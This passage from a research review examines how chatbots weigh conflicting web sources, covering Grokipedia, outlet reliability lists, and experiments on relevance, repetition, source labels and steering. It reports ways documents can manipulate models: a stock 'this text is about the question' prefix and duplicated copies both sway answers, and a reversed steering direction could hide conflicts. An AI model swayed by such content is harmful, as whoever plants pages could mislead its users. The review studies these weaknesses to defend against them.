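| Phi-3 Medium, trained on explanations and answers | 57.3 | 47.3 |

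All three did worse when the snippets conflicted, although those questions may also have been harder for other reasons. The last two rows show the effect of extra training. Training Phi-3 on the workers' one-sentence explanations of their choices, rather than on answers alone, raised its score on conflict questions by 2.9 points, or about six questions out of roughly 207. The gain on questions without a conflict was 5.9 points. The explanations seem to have made the model better at answering from snippets in general, with little sign that it learned to resolve conflicts in particular.

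These models are from 2024, and the scoring doesn't suit contested questions, because an answer that gave both dates and said the sources disagreed would have counted as wrong.

The workers most often chose the answer that more of the results supported. This is reasonable when results are independent, but many websites copy each other.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. xAI argues that Wikipedia's editors lean left and give conservative views too little space, and it promised to "purge out the propaganda". Yet Grokipedia started from Wikipedia's own text, which Wikipedia's licence allows anyone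 to copy. According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk said that his programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete".

In *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) measured how much Grok had changed Wikipedia's articles. They started with the 20,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles and found 17,790 with a usable counterpart on Grokipedia in November 2025. They combined eight measures of similarity in wording, meaning and style into one score. The pairs fell into two groups, with 34 per cent very similar and 66 per cent substantially different. In the second group, Grokipedia's articles averaged 8,983 words to Wikipedia's 6,915, but had 21 references per 1,000 words to Wikipedia's 35. The sample probably contains too many contentious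 subjects to represent either encyclopedia as a whole.

Mohammadi and Yasseri also scored each news outlet that the articles cited on a left-to-right scale. The scores differed little within the similar pairs. In the other pairs, Grokipedia's news sources were further right on average, especially in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. Many individual Grokipedia articles had news sources further left than Wikipedia's, however, and the news sources still leaned left overall. In an earlier version of the study, Yasseri and Mohammadi put the average at 31 points left of centre for Wikipedia and 25 for Grokipedia, on a scale that runs to 100.

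If biased editors were the main reason for Wikipedia's choice of news outlets, a model built to correct their bias should have shifted the scores by more than six points, though Musk could reply that many of Grok's sources came from the articles it copied. The scores are based on the audiences that outlets attract on social media, so they don't measure whether an article is slanted or accurate.

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that articles with more editorial conflict on Wikipedia were more likely to appear on Grokipedia, and that Grok was more likely to rewrite those with recent controversy. A search on a contested subject may therefore find two encyclopedias that disagree. On a less contested subject, it may find the same text in both, which a model could mistake for independent confirmation.

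Readers can't edit Grokipedia. They submit suggestions through a form, and Grok accepts or rejects them. In the first months the typical decision took about three minutes, but decisions stopped on 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson checked 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision in the three months that followed. Several readers had asked Grok to add SpaceX's stock market listing in June, without result. The text was also unchanged on all of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after the stop. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

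The log of earlier decisions is unreliable as well. After Grok rewrote much of the encyclopedia in March, the log began to list many accepted suggestions as rejected, including some whose content was still in the articles. Grokipedia also has no talk pages, so a chatbot checking whether anyone disputed one of its sentences would have little to consult.

Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him. A second article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. He still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, because it finds details and context that they miss. Wikipedia's article on him had no errors, but it dwelt on trivial events and contained no criticism of his work.

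### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

Early in 2026 Ahrefs, a company that sells data about web searches, tested ChatGPT with 13.6 million prompts. More than 263,000 responses (1.9 per cent) cited Grokipedia, while 2.9 million (21 per cent) cited the English Wikipedia. The figures come from a report in The Verge, which beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reproduces in part. These were test prompts, so the rates for real users may differ.

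Webtree Online, a marketing blog, also lists about 8,600 Gemini responses that cite Grokipedia and 7,700 citations from Microsoft's Copilot, but it doesn't give the number of prompts for either count. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether the two systems used Grokipedia less than ChatGPT did or Ahrefs tested them less.

In March, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026) reported a wider Ahrefs count covering several AI systems, with 356,200 citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia. That is a ratio of 1 to 70, compared with 1 to 11 in the earlier ChatGPT test. The wider count includes systems that cite Grokipedia much less, so the difference doesn't show that Grokipedia's share of citations had fallen. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, rely heavily on ordinary search rankings, where Grokipedia's average position was about 41 and Wikipedia's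 was about 12.

Grokipedia then seems to have dropped in search results. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, estimates from Ahrefs data that Grokipedia's monthly visits from search fell from more than 1.16 million in February to fewer than 210,000 in April. Systems that depend on search rankings probably cited it less too.

Overall rates also don't show which questions lead to Grokipedia. Dataconomy reports that when the Guardian put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, a version of ChatGPT, the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. ChatGPT cited it on obscure subjects, including claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the Guardian had previously debunked, but not on subjects where journalists had already publicised Grokipedia's errors, such as HIV/AIDS and the attack on the US Capitol. Obscure questions carry a particular risk because the search results may contain no other page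 to contradict a wrong one, leaving the model with no conflict to disclose.

Citation counts can also underestimate how often a model uses a source. According to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, some ChatGPT answers appeared to use Grokipedia's content without citing it.

### Who decides which outlets are reliable

One way to keep bad pages out is to consult a list of reliable outlets, the best known of which is the English Wikipedia's. When an outlet comes up repeatedly in arguments, editors discuss its record and publish a rating, such as "generally reliable" or "generally unreliable". They can also deprecate an outlet, which means editors should normally avoid citing it, or blacklist it, which makes the software block links to it. The ratings also influence which views an article covers, and how prominently, through the due weight rule.

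In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes the charge against Wikipedia's source list and defends the list. Larry Sanger argues that political bias leads editors to accept CNN and The Washington Post but avoid The Federalist and The Epoch Times. He wants Wikipedia to abolish what he calls "source blacklists" and allow parallel articles written from declared viewpoints. Several Republican politicians have taken up the complaint, and some have demanded the names of Wikipedia's volunteer arbitrators.

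DiResta replies that Wikipedia's rules are public and that anyone can join the discussions. She thinks many critics want to rehabilitate outlets that spread falsehoods, such as that vaccines cause autism or that Donald Trump won the 2020 election. She has a personal stake, since Grokipedia's first article about her falsely said that her research team had censored 22 million tweets.

Public discussion is a good answer to the complaint that editors decide in secret, but it doesn't answer Sanger's complaint, because editors who share a political outlook can still reach a biased result. A better test for bias would compare the ratings editors gave to outlets on the left and right with similar records of error and correction.

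The same difficulty arises when researchers use the list to judge Grokipedia. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reports that 6.0 per cent of its citations, or 2.6 million, are to domains that Wikipedia's editors have rated generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted. That percentage is twice Wikipedia's. On controversial subjects, nearly 22 per cent of Grokipedia's articles cite a blacklisted source, compared with 2.0 per cent of Wikipedia's.

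These figures assume the list is sound, which is the point in dispute, so Musk could object to them. But the study behind them, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), also found that Grokipedia cites more sources that outside scholars rate as low quality. Grokipedia cites Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, 42 times, and readers hardly need a rating to judge that source. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) avoided the list by sorting sources by type. In a sample of 200 core topics from September 2026, Grokipedia devoted a smaller share of its citations to academic work than Wikipedia did in 88 per cent of the pairs.

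A chatbot that filtered its search results by such a list would avoid some falsehoods but lose useful pages. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini only snippets from trusted sites, its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 67 to 62. The filter may have removed snippets that contained the answer. In a political dispute, such a filter could also remove the best evidence of what one side believes.

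The choice of outlets doesn't always determine the answer. DiResta tried an AI search tool on Truth Social, Trump's social network, and the tool cited almost nothing but conservative outlets. When she asked whether the 2020 election was stolen, it answered no. She attributes this to the Fox News articles it relied on, which acknowledged that it was not.

### The language of the question

A question in French will usually bring up French pages, and these may give a national version of events. Wikipedia's editors add to this by choosing which subjects to edit. *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors* found that the more exclusively a subject concerned one country, the larger the share of its editors who came from that country.

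In 1809 Napoleon's army fought the Austrians near Vienna. The French call it the Battle of Essling and the Austrians call it the Battle of Aspern, so the name used in a query can favour one side's pages. *Converging “Truths”?*, a working paper, traces the history of the French and German Wikipedia articles about the battle. Until 2007 each article named its own side as the winner. The German one put French casualties at about 30,000 and the French one at 21,000. Neither article then mentioned the battle's other name, so someone who read only one had little reason to suspect a dispute.

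The two articles have since become much more similar. The French one now describes an Austrian victory that had no strategic effect, and by 2024 the casualty figures were 26,500 in French and 27,000 in German. Each article also mentions the other name.

The working paper reports a similar trend across more than 100 battles, focusing on 14 major language editions over two decades. Early on, articles in the winners' languages tended to be older, longer and closer to the average account. The editions then came to agree more in their figures and text. This happened faster after editors linked the articles across languages and adopted standard summary boxes, which made differences easier to spot. The editors who added these features may have been those most interested in reconciling the accounts, so the features may explain only part of the speedup.

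The casualty figures are better evidence of convergence than the text. To compare texts, the researchers measured each version's distance from an average of the 2020 versions in more than 50 languages. Short early articles would have moved towards that average just by growing into full ones, even if their authors still disagreed. Even when two editions agree, one may have copied the other's mistake.

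All the battles took place more than 150 years ago, and editors have less reason to agree about a border that two governments still claim. The paper also compares encyclopedias and does not test chatbots, which may search in English whatever language the user writes in. A direct test would put the same question to a chatbot in French and German and record which pages it opened. A chatbot can reduce the risk by searching for both names in both languages, but it also has to read the whole page. The casualty figures for Aspern-Essling, for example, are in the summary box, one of the parts that Yasseri and Mohammadi's software discarded.

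## How a model chooses when its documents disagree

When a search returns pages from both sides of the dispute over the dam, the model has to turn them into an answer. Usually the system has no explicit rules for weighing one page against another, so the answer depends on tendencies the model acquired in training. Researchers study these tendencies by changing one feature of the documents at a time and checking whether the answer changes.

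### Relevance to the question

In an early study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) looked for the features of a web page that lead a model to adopt the page's answer. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they searched Google for pages supporting either answer and extracted the most relevant passage of about 500 tokens from each page. Their tests on Llama-2 used 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

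In each contest, the model saw one passage arguing for yes and one arguing for no, and had to answer from those alone. A passage's win rate is the share of its contests in which the model gave that passage's answer. If a passage defending aspartame is paired with six opposing passages, once in each order, and the model gives its answer in nine of the 12 contests, its win rate is 75 per cent.

In every model except GPT-4, win rates rose strongly with how closely a passage's meaning matched the question. Wan and colleagues then edited the passages. Starting a passage with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question, raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone had little effect on the win rate or lowered it.

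The added sentence contains no evidence about aspartame, so a model that follows it is making a mistake that any website owner can exploit. The finding on references is harder to interpret because a language model wrote them into the text, so ignoring them may have been sensible. The researchers also left out web addresses and dates, so the models often couldn't tell a regulator from a blog. Some of the questions weren't real disputes. For example, two pages disagreed about whether coral snakes live in Africa because one covered only American species.

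The five models in the study, which included GPT-4 and Claude Instant, are now several generations old. The study is useful today mainly for its method, which later work has extended to other features of the documents.

### Order and prior knowledge

Document order affects some models much more than others. According to *MillStone*'s summary of ConflictBank, a large 2024 dataset of conflicting claims, larger models favoured whichever evidence came later. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found no consistent pattern across models. Weaker models, such as Qwen3-8B, could do notably better when the correct evidence came first. Order had less effect on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and o3-mini was the most stable.

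A model's own memory can also conflict with its documents. Earlier studies disagreed about how often models stick to their memory, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to how each study set up the conflict. Some showed the model a single document, some first had it commit to its own answer, and others told it which source to use. When a single document contradicted their memory, models followed it at least 95 per cent of the time in nearly every test. The exception was a Llama model, which did so only 72 per cent of the time for the best-known facts.

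All five models the paper tested for this were less likely to follow a document's version of a fact when the fact was more popular. That supports the suspicion that DynamicQA's static facts were easy to overwrite because they were obscure. It also suggests that models may be less likely to follow a correction to a famous article than a correction to a little-read one.

Models change their answers less readily once they have seen both sides. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models that started with one supporting and one opposing document needed more new evidence to change their answer than models that started with only their memory. Seeing confirming evidence first made them even less likely to change their answer. Repeating a document still had some effect, though less than before. Llama-3.1-70B gave less weight to paraphrases of a document it had already seen than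 to new documents, but paraphrases sometimes influenced smaller models more.

### Who said it, and how often

Most documents come with a source's name attached. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much the name matters in 13 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They used invented people, buildings and companies, so that the models could have no memory of them. Each test showed two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality, and asked for that fact. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, first with the tables unlabelled and then with each one credited to an invented source. The source preference is the difference between the two:

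SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50, and that probability rises to 0.65 when a civil registry backs A and a social media user backs B. The source preference is then 0.15 in favour of the registry.

On average across 7,440 pairs of tables, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Government agencies ranked first overall. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

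Repetition easily overturned these preferences. When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice, every model preferred it to the government's. This shifted the preference by 30 percentage points on average. Showing one copy from each of two users shifted it by 34 points, but naming both users above a single copy shifted it by only 6. The models were responding to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many sources it came from. Search results contain many such copies, including the Grokipedia articles that reuse Wikipedia's text. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

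When a model has only two invented tables to rely on, the best reply would be that the question can't be settled. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as an option, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4 per cent. Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59 per cent, which fell to 46 per cent when the tables were attributed to named sources. The models might have chosen the option more often if the test had allowed step-by-step reasoning.

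Source labels can also change how a model judges an opinion. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as healthcare and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement under ten different descriptions of its author but with identical wording, producing 192,000 ratings.

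When no author was named, average agreement was mostly above 90 per cent. When the author was given as "a person from China", agreement fell in all four models, and most in the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner. On international politics, it dropped by 24 points for Deepseek, 14 for Grok 2 and under 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

Deepseek rated a statement in favour of recognising Taiwan as an independent state at 85 per cent when it was attributed to "a person" and at zero when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95 per cent to zero when the statement was attributed to an American. In these cases the models seem to have rated whether the opinion suited its author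 instead of whether it was well argued. Labelling documents so that a model can attribute each view to its holder may therefore also distort how the model assesses those views.

### Does information about a source's record help?

A label should be more useful if it describes how reliable a source has been. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* with the CONFACT dataset. They took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had judged true or false, turned each one into a yes-or-no question and collected the top ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims (19 per cent), and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

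The researchers then added ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. They used the ratings to drop pages from unreliable outlets, to rank passages partly by credibility, or to place a description of the outlet beside each passage when the model wrote its answer. The table shows results for the 611 claims as macro-F1, which averages performance on true and false claims so that the more common kind doesn't dominate.

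| Method | Llama-3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no source information | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Majority vote across passages | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Unreliable outlets dropped | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Credibility used in ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Description beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Description plus step-by-step reasoning | 68.3 | 73.9 |

Describing the outlets at the answer stage worked best, but it improved on a direct answer by only about two points. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain for Llama, which these figures don't support. Step-by-step reasoning alone took Llama to 68.5. Ranking by credibility made results worse, probably because the most credible page doesn't always have the relevant evidence. The ratings are also one website's judgments, so they are open to the same objections as Wikipedia's list of outlets.

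Majority voting was 80 per cent accurate for Llama, but 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a program that always answered no would also have scored 80 per cent, with a macro-F1 of 44. The vote must have come out as no almost every time. Ge and colleagues blame misleading pages that outnumber reliable ones, though a general tendency to answer no would produce the same scores.

People found the task hard too. Four researchers each judged ten of the claims. They were right about half the time, with or without the ratings, and often answered that they were unsure.

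### How far arguments move a model

Most of these tests use questions that have a correct answer, but *MillStone* covers matters of opinion, such as whether schools should require uniforms. Its 107 issues come from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments on American controversies. The site also supplied 517 arguments in favour and 498 against. ProCon's questions are often worded in a way that favours one side, so the researchers had a model rewrite them in neutral terms.

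Each prompt asked the model to choose between two positions and came with one of four mixes of arguments:

- no arguments, to find the model's starting position
- arguments for one side only
- three arguments for one side and one for the other
- equal numbers for both sides

The researchers varied the wording of the question and the order of the arguments, and ran each version 15 times. Five models each answered 105,930 prompts covering all 107 issues. The other four, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini, answered prompts on only the ten issues that most divided the first five.

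The open-mindedness score for an issue is

OM = 100/9 × Σ *w* × |*p* − *p*₀| × *flip*

Here *p*₀ is the share of answers in favour when the model has no arguments, and *p* is the share with a given mix. *Flip* is 1 if the majority answer changed sides and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* is 3 for a balanced mix, 2 for a three-to-one mix and 1 for a one-sided mix. Suppose a model starts at 67 per cent in favour. Three-to-one arguments against the position lower that share to 14 per cent and one-sided ones to 5 per cent, while the other mixes leave the majority in favour. The sum is 2 × 0.53 + 1 × 0.62 = 1.68, and the score is about 19.

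Averaged over all 107 issues, the scores ran from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. On the ten divisive issues, Grok 3 scored highest at 10.6, 39 per cent above the median. No sensible model could score near the maximum of 100. A model would score 100 only if it started entirely in favour of a position and turned entirely against it even after reading only arguments for it. A model that started entirely in favour, turned against the position whenever most of the arguments opposed it, and split evenly when the arguments were balanced would score about 33.

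Models often took a firm position before they had seen any arguments. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6 per cent), at least 95 per cent of the initial answers took the same side. All the models, for instance, always answered that AI is beneficial for society.

A single argument could still have a large effect. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law every time. When one argument in favour was added, it opposed the law 6.7 per cent of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue. Occasionally, arguments had the opposite of their intended effect. Giving Llama 3.1 8B only arguments against banning TikTok made it 12 points more likely to support a ban.

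When Claude Opus 4 had no arguments to read, it refused to choose a side 83 per cent of the time on gun control and 69 per cent on sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. It stopped refusing once the prompt included any arguments, even balanced ones. A developer who trains a model to stay neutral on such questions can't assume that it will stay neutral after a web search. But the prompts demanded a choice, and the model might have summarised both sides if asked an open question.

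### Is it good to be easily moved?

The name MillStone refers to John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that a free society depends on hearing opposing views. But MillStone also describes its score as a measure of how open a model is to manipulation, and takes no position on whether a high score is good or bad.

The case for letting documents change a model's answer is that its initial answer has no special authority. That answer may only reflect which phrases were most common in the training data, and a model that ignored new documents could never correct it and would gain nothing from searching. The case against is that other people choose the documents. If one argument can reverse an answer, anyone who gets a page into the search results can strongly influence what users read. Companies and campaigners already try to write pages that chatbots will pick up.

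Both arguments are sound, but they concern different reasons for a model to change its answer. A model should respond to a new argument or piece of evidence, but not to a second copy of the same table or a sentence saying that the page is relevant. By that standard, the models that Schuster and colleagues tested were too easily swayed. MillStone can't show whether its own nine models have the same fault, because its arguments were all real and distinct. The swing on the Affordable Care Act still looks excessive, since opposition to the law collapsed even though several arguments against it remained in the prompt.

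The score gives the most weight to a model that changes sides after reading balanced arguments. This is an odd thing to reward, because equal numbers of arguments are a reason to become less certain but seldom a reason to adopt the opposite view. Part of the problem is that the models had to choose a side and could not answer that people disagree and explain why.

### Noticing a conflict and reporting it

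In *WikiContradict*, Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would give that kind of answer. They started from tags that Wikipedia editors attach to inconsistent articles, confirmed that 130 were valid, and wrote 253 questions whose answers depend on which of two passages one reads. One article said both that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse and that two do. About a third of the conflicts have to be inferred. For example, one passage said that 761 people survived the sinking of the Lusitania, while another said that 1,195 of the 1,959 people aboard died, which leaves 764.

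People graded five models' answers to 48 of the questions. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both versions, made clear that they conflict and favoured neither. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model simply received both passages, and when the prompt also asked for an answer that reflected the whole context, including any contradictions.

| Model | Both passages (%) | Asked to reflect contradictions (%) |
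|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.2 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | 10.4 | 43.8 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 10.4 |

With only one passage, the same models answered correctly 83 to 98 per cent of the time, so they had no trouble reading the text. Swapping the order of the two passages made little difference. In most failures, the model took one side without mentioning the conflict. The instruction helped far more when the conflict was plain. Llama-3 reached 60 per cent on those questions but only 18 per cent on those that needed some reasoning.

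When Hou and colleagues asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 identified the conflict about 88 per cent of the time. It could evidently recognise many conflicts that it left out of its answers. But when the researchers edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 said so only 44 per cent of the time and otherwise reported a contradiction that wasn't there. Some of its apparent skill at detection therefore came from a tendency to answer yes. The same tendency may have raised the detection rate in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, in which models detected conflicts in more than 89.8 per cent of cases.

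Two short passages are much easier to compare than a page of search results. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) built ConfRAG, a dataset of 1,814 questions with an average of 9.58 web pages each. A typical page is about 2,000 words long. The pages contradict each other on 57.2 per cent of the questions, such as whether to avoid dairy products during a cold. That is more than double the share Liu and colleagues found in ordinary searches, but Yuan, Kong and colleagues selected for controversy.

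Each model received five of the pages and had to group them by the answer they gave, state each group's answer and list the reasons for it. The first score measures how well the model's groups match those of human annotators, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The second measures how many of the annotators' answers the model recovered, and the third measures how many of their reasons it recovered.

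| | Grouping | Answers | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Human volunteers | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that even strong models struggle with contradictory pages, but the marking was harsh. A program looked for exact keywords, so a correct answer in other words could earn nothing. Even people recovered only half of the answers by this measure, and GPT-4.1 was not far behind them. In the grouping task, GPT-4.1 also scored zero whenever it broke the rules, for instance by putting one page in two groups. It broke them about 24 per cent of the time, and without those cases its average would be roughly 0.61.

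The prompt told the models how many groups to form, which made the test easier in one respect than real use, where a chatbot has to work out the number of positions itself. GPT-4.1's score for recovering answers fell from 0.48 with two positions to 0.32 with four, so when a dispute has several sides, a model may leave some out even if it reports that the dispute exists.

### Choosing a document and disclosing the conflict

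In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) looked inside a model for the point at which it settles on one document. They mainly used a version of Qwen with 0.8 billion weights and repeated part of the work on Gemma 3, which has 1 billion. Each test gave the model a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one pair, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989.

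As a model processes text, each layer reads a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds to it. Assefa and Cho recorded this list while the model wrote its answers and sorted the recordings by which document the answer came from. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other:

*v* = (*μ*₂ − *μ*₁) / ‖*μ*₂ − *μ*₁‖

Here *μ*₂ is the average for answers from document 2, and *μ*₁ is the average for answers from document 1. Dividing the difference by its length leaves only its direction. To score a new answer, the researchers measured how far its recording lay along *v*.

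At layer 13 of Qwen's 24, a randomly chosen answer from document 2 scored higher than a randomly chosen answer from document 1 in 99 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The result held when the researchers swapped the documents, so the direction did not merely reflect which one came first.

A pattern like this could be a by-product of the choice, so the next step was to change it. The researchers added a multiple of *v* to the residual stream while the model was answering:

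*h*′ = *h* + *δ* × RMS(*h*) × *v*

Here *h* is the original list, RMS(*h*) is the typical size of its numbers, and *δ* sets the strength and direction of the push. Researchers call this steering. Without it, 51.5 per cent of 200 answers came from document 2. With *δ* at +3, the share rose to 74.7 per cent of the answers that used one identifiable document, and at −3 it fell to 32.2 per cent. Pushing in a random direction changed almost nothing. The effect was much weaker in Gemma, where steering changed 28 answers out of 960, compared with 2 for a random push.

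The researchers also traced the signal to about 156 of Qwen's neurons (small components within its layers), mostly in layers 11 to 14. The signal in these neurons was stronger when the documents contradicted each other than when they matched, so it wasn't simply a result of having two documents to read.

When explicitly prompted to report any disagreement, Qwen did so in 529 of 1,500 answers (35.3 per cent). In 336 answers (22.4 per cent of the total), it also avoided choosing a side. Under the study's ordinary prompt, it disclosed a conflict only 10.9 per cent of the time, but that prompt gave it little encouragement to do so because it told the model to resolve any conflict with known facts.

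Using the same method, Assefa and Cho found a separate direction that distinguished answers that disclosed the conflict from answers that didn't. It was clearest at layer 17, just before the model began to write, and it separated the two kinds of answer in 77 per cent of comparisons, much less cleanly than the direction for document choice. That direction was clearest at layer 13, while the model was writing the answer. The researchers conclude that choosing a source and disclosing a conflict are different internal states. The evidence is consistent with this, but they fitted the two directions under different prompts, which may explain some of the contrast.

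They then took 109 questions on which Qwen had ignored the request to disclose and whose answers it didn't seem to know from memory. Steering along the disclosure direction produced 20 disclosures at one strength and 29 at a higher one. Adding a second direction, meant to stop the model from falling back on one side, raised the total to 46. Of the 109 answers, 27 took no side and 56 remained one-sided. In the Pokémon example, the model first gave the wrong year, 1989, but after steering it gave both dates and said that the documents alone could not settle the question.

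A developer could use these signals to flag answers that rely on one side of a conflict without mentioning the other. The choice signal becomes clear only after the model starts answering, so a system might have to withhold the reply and rewrite it. All 109 test questions involved a real conflict, so the 46 successes don't measure how often the same push would make a model report conflicts that don't exist, as GPT-4 did in WikiContradict. Assefa and Cho point out that someone could reverse the method to make a model hide conflicts.

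The biggest limitation is that Qwen 0.8B is much smaller than the models in commercial chatbots. It may fail to disclose conflicts partly because it follows instructions poorly, and larger models may handle competing sources in different layers or by different means. Disclosure steering has been shown only in Qwen, on short factual questions with two documents, and another language model judged whether each answer disclosed the conflict. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) finds internal signs of conflict in Llama-3.1-8B and similar patterns in the 20-billion-weight GPT-OSS. This makes it more plausible that larger models detect disagreements internally, but it is still unclear whether steering would make them disclose those disagreements to the user.

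## What a balanced answer requires

How a chatbot should answer when its sources disagree depends on why they disagree. It can usually ignore the disagreement if one source is an outdated page, but not if historians dispute the point.

### Five kinds of disagreement

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) built a test at Google based on this idea. Their dataset, CONFLICTS, sorts search results into five types and sets out how a model should answer for each.

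| Type | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? One page says 10 April 1912, another just April 1912. | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city. | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Some pages recommend it and others warn against it. | Describe the debate and summarise each view neutrally |
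| Outdated information | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? Pages say 35, 37 or 38. | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones if useful |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? It began on 4 April 2017, but one page gives 30 May, the date of the last episode. | Ignore the wrong page and give the right date |

Annotators distinguished complementary information from a real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably accept all the answers. That can be hard to decide. In the diabetes example, one page says that fasting reduced weight and insulin needs in a few small studies, and another says that people with diabetes shouldn't fast. Someone could accept both, because a diet can have benefits and still be unsafe for many patients. A good answer would separate whether fasting has benefits from whether it is safe before describing any debate.

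The CONFLICTS dataset has 458 questions with about nine search results each. Two annotators classified each question separately and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 cases, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in only 5. Cattan and colleagues chose questions likely to produce conflicts, so ordinary searches will have a different mix. They also gave annotators longer passages than Google's snippets, which could make sources seem to conflict when they didn't. For a question about when Toyota "first came", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full pages showed that these dates referred to different events in the company's history.

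With an ordinary prompt, 59 to 68 per cent of the models' answers took the right form. Where a question had one correct answer, the models included it about 90 per cent of the time, so they often gave the right facts but presented them badly. When the researchers told the models the correct type of conflict, the share of answers in the right form rose by 24 points on average, compared with only 9 points when the models had to identify the type themselves before answering. The best model identified the type correctly 65 per cent of the time.

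The table shows the percentage of answers in the right form for Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, which did best with the ordinary prompt.

| Type of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Type predicted by the model | Correct type given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
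| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

Cattan and colleagues read 40 of this model's failures. On questions where opinions conflicted, it gave only one view or leaned heavily towards one. On questions with a single answer, it often hedged by offering several. A general instruction to be more balanced would therefore help on the first kind of question and hurt on the second. Predicting the type also lowered the score on questions without a conflict, by nearly four points.

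The size of these gains depends heavily on the marking. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on 406 of the questions in October 2026. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning scored 88 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the original study, mainly because their automated marker was more lenient. Giving it the correct type added 7 points instead of 22. Predicted types added about 4 points according to one marker and nothing according to another. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers planted a false statement in one page of a set that otherwise agreed, it recognised the resulting conflict as misinformation in only about half the cases.

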